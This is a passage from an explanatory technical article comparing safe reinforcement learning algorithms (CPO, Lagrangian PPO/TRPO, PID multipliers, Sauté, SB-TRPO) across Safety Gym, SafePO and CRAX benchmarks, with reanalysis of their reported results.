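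A heavy penalty can produce this outcome. In the 2017 CPO paper, Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot using TRPO with fixed penalties. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot earned high reward but incurred massive costs, while with a penalty of 5 it kept cost low but never learned to earn reward. An adjustable penalty may cause the same problem if it rises before the robot has learned to walk, since early attempts at walking bring collisions but little reward. Ray and colleagues did not test this explanation. They observed that ordinary reinforcement learning could teach Doggo to walk, and that constrained learning could find useful policies for robots that don't need to learn to walk, but that the constrained agents struggled to do both at once.

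*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that safe learning algorithms without a model of the environment did learn on the easier Goal task with Doggo. Across the same experiments, PPO-Lagrangian did worse on both reward and safety with a limit of 2 than with a limit of 25, so a stricter limit is not necessarily safer.

The Point results are better evidence of safe behaviour. With the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian achieved 0.565 of PPO's return with a violation score of 0.014, and a robot cannot get that much return by idling. Ray and colleagues concluded that constrained learning could make progress on these tasks, or even solve them, when the robot did not have the added difficulty of walking. However, the tasks only tested whether robots could avoid simulated clutter. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that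 includes the Safety Gym work, Achiam (2021) wrote that the benchmark can show whether a learning procedure is well designed, but is not useful for judging the safety of a system meant for the real world.

### The reversal of the CPO result

CPO performed poorly, contradicting the paper that had introduced it two years earlier. Joshua Achiam was first author on that paper and one of the two lead authors on the 2019 paper, so the poor results were not due to a rival implementing CPO carelessly.

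Achiam and colleagues had tested CPO in five simulated environments based on two tasks. In Circle, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collected green apples and had to avoid red bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and, in Circle only, a simple humanoid. Each algorithm ran with five seeds in the point-mass environments and ten in the others, more than the 2019 experiments used.

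Those tests mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimization, which is essentially TRPO-Lagrangian. The researchers gave it the same trust region as CPO and used the better of two learning rates for its multiplier. CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, while primal-dual optimization frequently overcorrected or undercorrected. With the ant in Circle, primal-dual optimization kept cost roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th update, and then cost spiked. In the point-mass environments, the researchers also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of zero. That kept cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the return.

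In 2019 Ray and colleagues found that CPO exceeded the limit on nearly every task, while the Lagrangian agents "more-or-less reliably" stayed within it. OpenAI's announcement described the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field".

The two papers' findings on the Lagrangian agents conflict less than they seem to. Achiam and colleagues had also found that the Lagrangian method they compared with CPO usually stayed within the limit by the end of training. They objected to its violations during training, which the 2019 violation score does not measure because it is taken at the end. The cost rate covers all of training, and the Lagrangian agents did much better on it than CPO, but spikes like the ant's could still go unnoticed in it. The 2019 results did overturn the claim that CPO reliably enforces its limit.

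Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's constraint violations to approximation errors and inferred that the Safety Gym tasks were harder than those on which CPO had been tested before. Achiam's thesis gives a more precise explanation. CPO constrains a prediction of the new policy's cost, and the experiments indicated that it kept this prediction within the limit. The actual cost still exceeded the limit, so the prediction was probably wrong. This would also explain why the Lagrangian agents did better, because their multiplier reflects past violations. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reports the same failure in later tests and attributes it to the same cause.

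The claim that the tasks were harder has weaker support, because Ray and colleagues inferred it from CPO's failure. It is plausible, since Safety Gym has random layouts and, in some tasks, moving obstacles, whereas the boundary in Circle never moves. But the 2019 experiments also used larger networks and limited the plain sum of costs instead of a discounted one.

The 2019 version of CPO also lacked the original's safety margin. That alone probably does not explain the reversal, because CPO still came close to respecting the limit when Achiam and colleagues tested it without the margin in 2017. But the margin had made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error in 2017, and it may matter more on tasks where the cost predictions are worse.

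Tuning is another possible cause. Achiam wrote in his thesis that reported differences between deep learning methods are often due to "subtle and undeclared differences in tuning", and Ray and colleagues had tuned each type of algorithm by hand. The gap in violation between CPO (0.593) and TRPO-Lagrangian (0.018) seems too large for tuning alone to explain.

Testing the 2019 version of CPO on Safety Gym's Circle task would have helped to separate these explanations. The task is similar to the one from 2017, but Ray and colleagues kept it for debugging and did not use it in the benchmark. If CPO had respected its limit on Circle, the harder tasks would be the more likely cause of its failure elsewhere. Otherwise, the more likely cause would be the changes to the algorithm and its settings.

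## How later researchers used and re-tested the agents

The Lagrangian agents came closest to meeting the cost limit in 2019, but the way they update their multiplier λ can make cost oscillate around that limit. Stooke and colleagues, who included Achiam, showed in 2020 that the plain update, which adds a multiple of the excess cost to λ after every batch, amounts to integral control, which responds to accumulated error. λ rises as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost gets back down to the limit. The high λ then pushes cost well below the limit, and λ falls slowly until cost exceeds the limit again. In one run with Doggo on the easier Button task, cost and λ oscillated like this throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

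On the same task, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues replaced the update with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in engineering:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess $J_c - d$, and $I$ is the running total of past excesses, kept at or above zero. $\partial$ is the increase in cost since an earlier batch, or zero if cost has fallen. The designer chooses the three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, the formula reduces to the old method.

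The earlier example, with a limit of 25 and average costs of 65, 35 and 20, shows what the proportional term does. The gains here are illustrative, with $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_P = 0.02$:

| Average episode cost | Excess | λ, integral term only | λ with the proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | +40 | 0.90 | 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70 |
| 35 | +10 | 1.00 | 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.20 |
| 20 | −5 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |

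With the proportional term, λ is highest when cost is highest, and it has already dropped by the time cost is below the limit. (In real training the higher λ would also have changed the later costs.)

The mathematical argument treats training as a continuous process that minimizes $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) = 0$. Combining the equations for $x$ and λ gives

$$\ddot{x} + \left(A + \beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{T}\right)\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g = 0$$

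where $\alpha$ is the learning rate of λ, $\beta$ is the strength of the proportional term, and $A$ depends on the curvature of $f$ and $g$. A weight on a spring obeys the same kind of equation. The last term pulls $x$ back towards the constraint and the middle term acts as friction. The matrix $\nabla g\,\nabla g^{T}$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the proportional term can add friction but never remove it. This is an argument about an idealized system, without the noise of real batches, and Stooke and colleagues left a more rigorous analysis to later work.

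The derivative term responds to rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. In a test on the Point robot's easier Goal task, the researchers raised the limit from 10 to 35 partway through training. With derivative control, cost rose more gradually towards the new limit and overshot it less.

Stooke and colleagues used four Safety Gym tasks for their main experiments, with cost limits of 25 for Point, 50 for Car and 50 or 200 for Doggo. They averaged four runs per setting and published the results as curves, without a table of final scores. They measured harm by adding up the cost above the limit over all training updates, counting batches below the limit as zero. This stops safe batches from cancelling unsafe ones, as happens in the 2019 cost rate. Adding the proportional term reduced the total on all four tasks for any learning rate $K_I$ below 0.1. On Doggo's harder Goal task, it removed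 most oscillations for $K_I$ above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to 0.1, so a designer could misjudge the learning rate by a large factor without doing much worse.

They called the results a new state of the art on Safety Gym. The comparison with their own Lagrangian baseline is fair because both ran in the same code. The comparison with the 2019 scores is much less direct because they did not use the starter agents, their policy network had a form of memory, their code normalized observations, and two of their three limits were higher than the 25 that Ray and colleagues had used throughout.

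### A test that found no gain

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) compared the PID method with TRPO-Lagrangian and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. Their own method, Sauté, gives the agent an extra observation showing the fraction of the episode's cost allowance that remains. With an allowance of 20, it starts at 1 and falls to 0.75 after five unsafe steps. Once the allowance runs out, the agent receives a penalty in place of the normal reward. The method is designed to keep every episode within the limit, not only the average.

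These are their results during training for the Point robot, on a modified Goal task with a limit of 20:

| Agent | Reward | Mean cost | 90th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2.89 | 16.18 | 52 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.21 | 52 |
| TRPO with PID | 2.90 | 18.24 | 52 |
| TRPO with Sauté | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0 |

The table is weak evidence against PID control. Plain TRPO, which ignores cost, was already within the limit on average, so there was little excess cost for λ to correct, and a better way of adjusting λ could hardly show an advantage. The researchers had set the limit near plain TRPO's average cost to show that an acceptable average can hide bad episodes. This happened with both Lagrangian agents, whose worst tenth of episodes had costs of at least 52, more than twice the limit. The researchers had also fixed the unsafe area in one place near the goal, whereas Safety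 Gym moves its hazards in every episode.

Two larger benchmarks support a narrower version of Stooke and colleagues' claim. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that PPO with a PID multiplier earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian during training and went far over the limit less often. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) found that the PID version violated the limit less during training on every easy task where either version violated it. But at the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian was within the limit more often. PID control seems mainly to reduce harm during training, which is what Stooke and colleagues designed it to do.

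### From the starter agents to SafePO

For Sauté RL, Sootla and colleagues built their versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC on the starter agents and used the repository's Lagrangian agents and CPO as baselines. They chose the starter agents only because the code already contained CPO and the Lagrangian algorithms. When they tried some tasks with a more modern library, they saw no drastic difference in performance. As far as they knew, Ray and colleagues had been the first to implement Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC.

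In 2022, using the Safety Starter Agents still required TensorFlow 1.13.1. Safety Gym had a similar problem because it controlled the MuJoCo simulator through mujoco-py, a package that its developers stopped supporting after 2021. The package also required particular compiler versions, which made it difficult to install. OmniSafe replaced the algorithms, and Ji and colleagues replaced the tasks with Safety-Gymnasium, which uses MuJoCo directly and installs with one command. They kept the Point, Car and Doggo robots, adjusted the first two to reduce shaking, and added new robots and tasks. They also released the Safe Policy Optimization library (SafePO) alongside it, with 16 algorithms, each in its own file.

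The Lagrangian approach remained a standard baseline after the code became outdated. In the doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) compared a new constrained algorithm with PPO in Lagrangian form and criticized such methods for often satisfying constraints poorly or oscillating.

### Old code against new

To check SafePO, Ji and colleagues ran it against the starter agents on ten tasks with a limit of 25. Four were navigation tasks from Safety Gym. The other six were velocity tasks, in which a simulated body has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. On the navigation tasks, with reward as a share of PPO's and cost as a multiple of the limit, the results were:

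| Task (level 1) | CPO, starter agents | CPO, SafePO | PPO-Lagrangian, starter agents | PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Button | 0.34 / 3.65 | 0.08 / 1.75 | 0.02 / 0.67 | 0.01 / 0.47 |
| Car Goal | 0.94 / 2.49 | 0.78 / 1.63 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.43 / 0.39 |
| Point Button | 0.70 / 3.01 | 0.12 / 1.61 | 0.17 / 0.96 | 0.22 / 1.32 |
| Point Goal | 0.81 / 1.99 | 0.78 / 1.10 | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.47 / 1.50 |

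*Each cell gives reward / cost. A cost above 1 breaks the limit.*

The starter agents' PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on all four tasks, while SafePO's met it on only two. Ji and colleagues nevertheless concluded that SafePO matched or outperformed the older code. Their summary score, average reward divided by average cost over all ten tasks, was 0.64 for SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian and 0.41 for the starter agents'.

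This ratio can hide violations. It has no threshold, so an agent with a reward of 0.4 at half the cost limit scores 0.8, the same as one with a reward of 1.2 at one and a half times the limit. It also lets very low cost on one task offset a violation on another, which Ray and colleagues' violation score prevents. SafePO's advantage comes entirely from the velocity tasks. On the four navigation tasks alone, the same calculation gives the starter agents 0.47 and SafePO 0.31.

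The 2019 implementation of CPO probably made the algorithm look worse than it had to. SafePO's version came closer to the cost limit on every navigation task. On Point Goal, it cut cost from 1.99 times the limit to 1.10 times for almost the same reward, though on the Button tasks it also lost most of the reward. Implementation cannot fully explain CPO's poor results in 2019, because SafePO's version still exceeded the limit on all four tasks, as did a third implementation that Ji and colleagues tested.

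Task difficulty probably matters too, since SafePO's CPO met the limit on all six velocity tasks. But Ji and colleagues also ran it on Circle, the task most like the one on which CPO had succeeded in 2017, and it exceeded the limit with four of five robots. With the Point robot, cost was 1.74 times the limit. Hard navigation with random obstacles cannot explain that result. The 2017 and 2023 Circle tasks are not identical, but the result still weakens the view that CPO failed only because Safety Gym was harder.

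The 2019 ranking of the agents also looks less secure. In 2019, TRPO-Lagrangian came about as close to staying within the limit as PPO-Lagrangian, and far closer than CPO. But on 20 navigation tasks, including Circle, SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on 14, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO did so on 8 each. Doggo remained difficult for PPO-Lagrangian, which earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward on Goal, Button and Push. TRPO-Lagrangian did better with Doggo on Push, earning 0.53 of PPO's reward while staying within the limit.

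### A larger test of PPO-Lagrangian

CRAX, a benchmark that Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026, runs both the simulation and the training on a graphics processor. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, or 24 cases. The researchers trained each agent for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as the Point and Car agents had in 2019, with ten seeds and a constraint limit of 25. The full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and they estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed close to a year.

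CRAX uses its own implementation of PPO-Lagrangian instead of OpenAI's code. This implementation was checked against OmniSafe's on a velocity task that both benchmarks share. Both implementations reached a reward of about 3,000, with cost oscillating around the limit.

| Algorithm | Cases within the limit | Cases with the highest reward among safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
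| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| PPO with PID | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| PPO with Sauté | 25% | 1 |

FOCOPS is a simpler method related to CPO. P3O raises its penalty on cost by a fixed percentage when the agent exceeds the cost limit, and lowers the penalty otherwise.

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable agent but, as in 2019, its safety came with lower reward. On the middle level of Point Goal, it earned a reward of 16.7 with a cost of 7.3, leaving most of its allowed cost unused, while P3O earned 64.1 with a cost of 23.4. The safety percentages exaggerate the difference between the two, because P3O's cost never exceeded 29 in the cases it failed.

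A follow-up experiment casts doubt on whether the constraint method caused PPO-Lagrangian's low rewards. Tomilin and colleagues had set PPO's clip range to 0.3. When they lowered it to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the easiest Point Push task rose from 25 to 81, and its cost stayed just under 25. FOCOPS, which does not use clipping and had earned more than PPO-Lagrangian before the change, earned 50 with its standard settings. On a task with a robot arm, the same change raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 38 to 109. Changing the learning rate of λ tenfold had a far smaller effect.

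Sootla and colleagues list 0.2 as the clip range in the starter agents. At that value, CRAX's PPO-Lagrangian earned 75 on Point Push, so the 2019 agents probably did not have this problem. Still, the result shows how easily a setting unrelated to safety can reverse a ranking of safe algorithms, a risk that Ray and colleagues also ran by tuning by hand.

CRAX also measures how much uncertainty comes from using few seeds. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% of the mean in each direction with three seeds, the number used in 2019, and about 22% with five. Adding more seeds narrowed it only slowly. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, so a small sample can make a result look more certain than it is.

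These figures apply to single tasks. Ray and colleagues averaged over 18 tasks, which removes some of the noise. The large gap in constraint violation between CPO and the Lagrangian agents is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gap in return between PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian could be. Some individual results in the SafePO comparison could also be due to chance, since Ji and colleagues used few seeds too. Tomilin and colleagues did not test CPO in CRAX, so their results cannot help settle the dispute about it.

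### A cost limit of zero

All these benchmarks allow some unsafe steps. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a limit above zero makes no sense when a single violation, such as a robot hitting a person, is a catastrophe. They took the constrained algorithms from SafePO and set the limit to zero.

The Lagrangian method lowers its penalty multiplier, λ, only when cost is below the limit. Cost is never negative, so with a limit of zero, λ can rise or stay still but cannot fall. If λ starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely until λ has risen enough, and if λ gets too high, the agent remains overcautious.

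When no policy in the trust region has zero predicted cost, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between CPO's updates and the direction of increasing reward on Car Circle. It was mostly around 90 degrees or more, so the updates typically left reward unchanged or reduced it.

Their alternative, SB-TRPO, asks each update for only part of the largest cost reduction available, 75% in the main experiments. If the best step in the trust region would lower predicted cost by 6, the update has to lower it by 4.5 and can use the remaining freedom to gain reward. On the harder Goal task with the Point robot, they found:

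| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes with no unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |

PPO-Lagrangian averaged 42 unsafe steps per episode with the limit set to zero, which exceeds even the usual limit of 25. CPO was the safest of the four methods but earned negative reward, so it had not learned the task. SB-TRPO achieved a better compromise between reward and safety, but it still behaved unsafely in about a third of episodes.

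Relaxing the limit to 15 did not help the older algorithms much. On the easier tasks, they used the extra allowance and became less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but safety clearly worsened.

No algorithm came close to perfect safety on the harder navigation tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, and they recommend additional safeguards when a trained policy is deployed. They assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting, where violations do no harm, so they don't address safe exploration, the problem for which OpenAI had released the starter agents.
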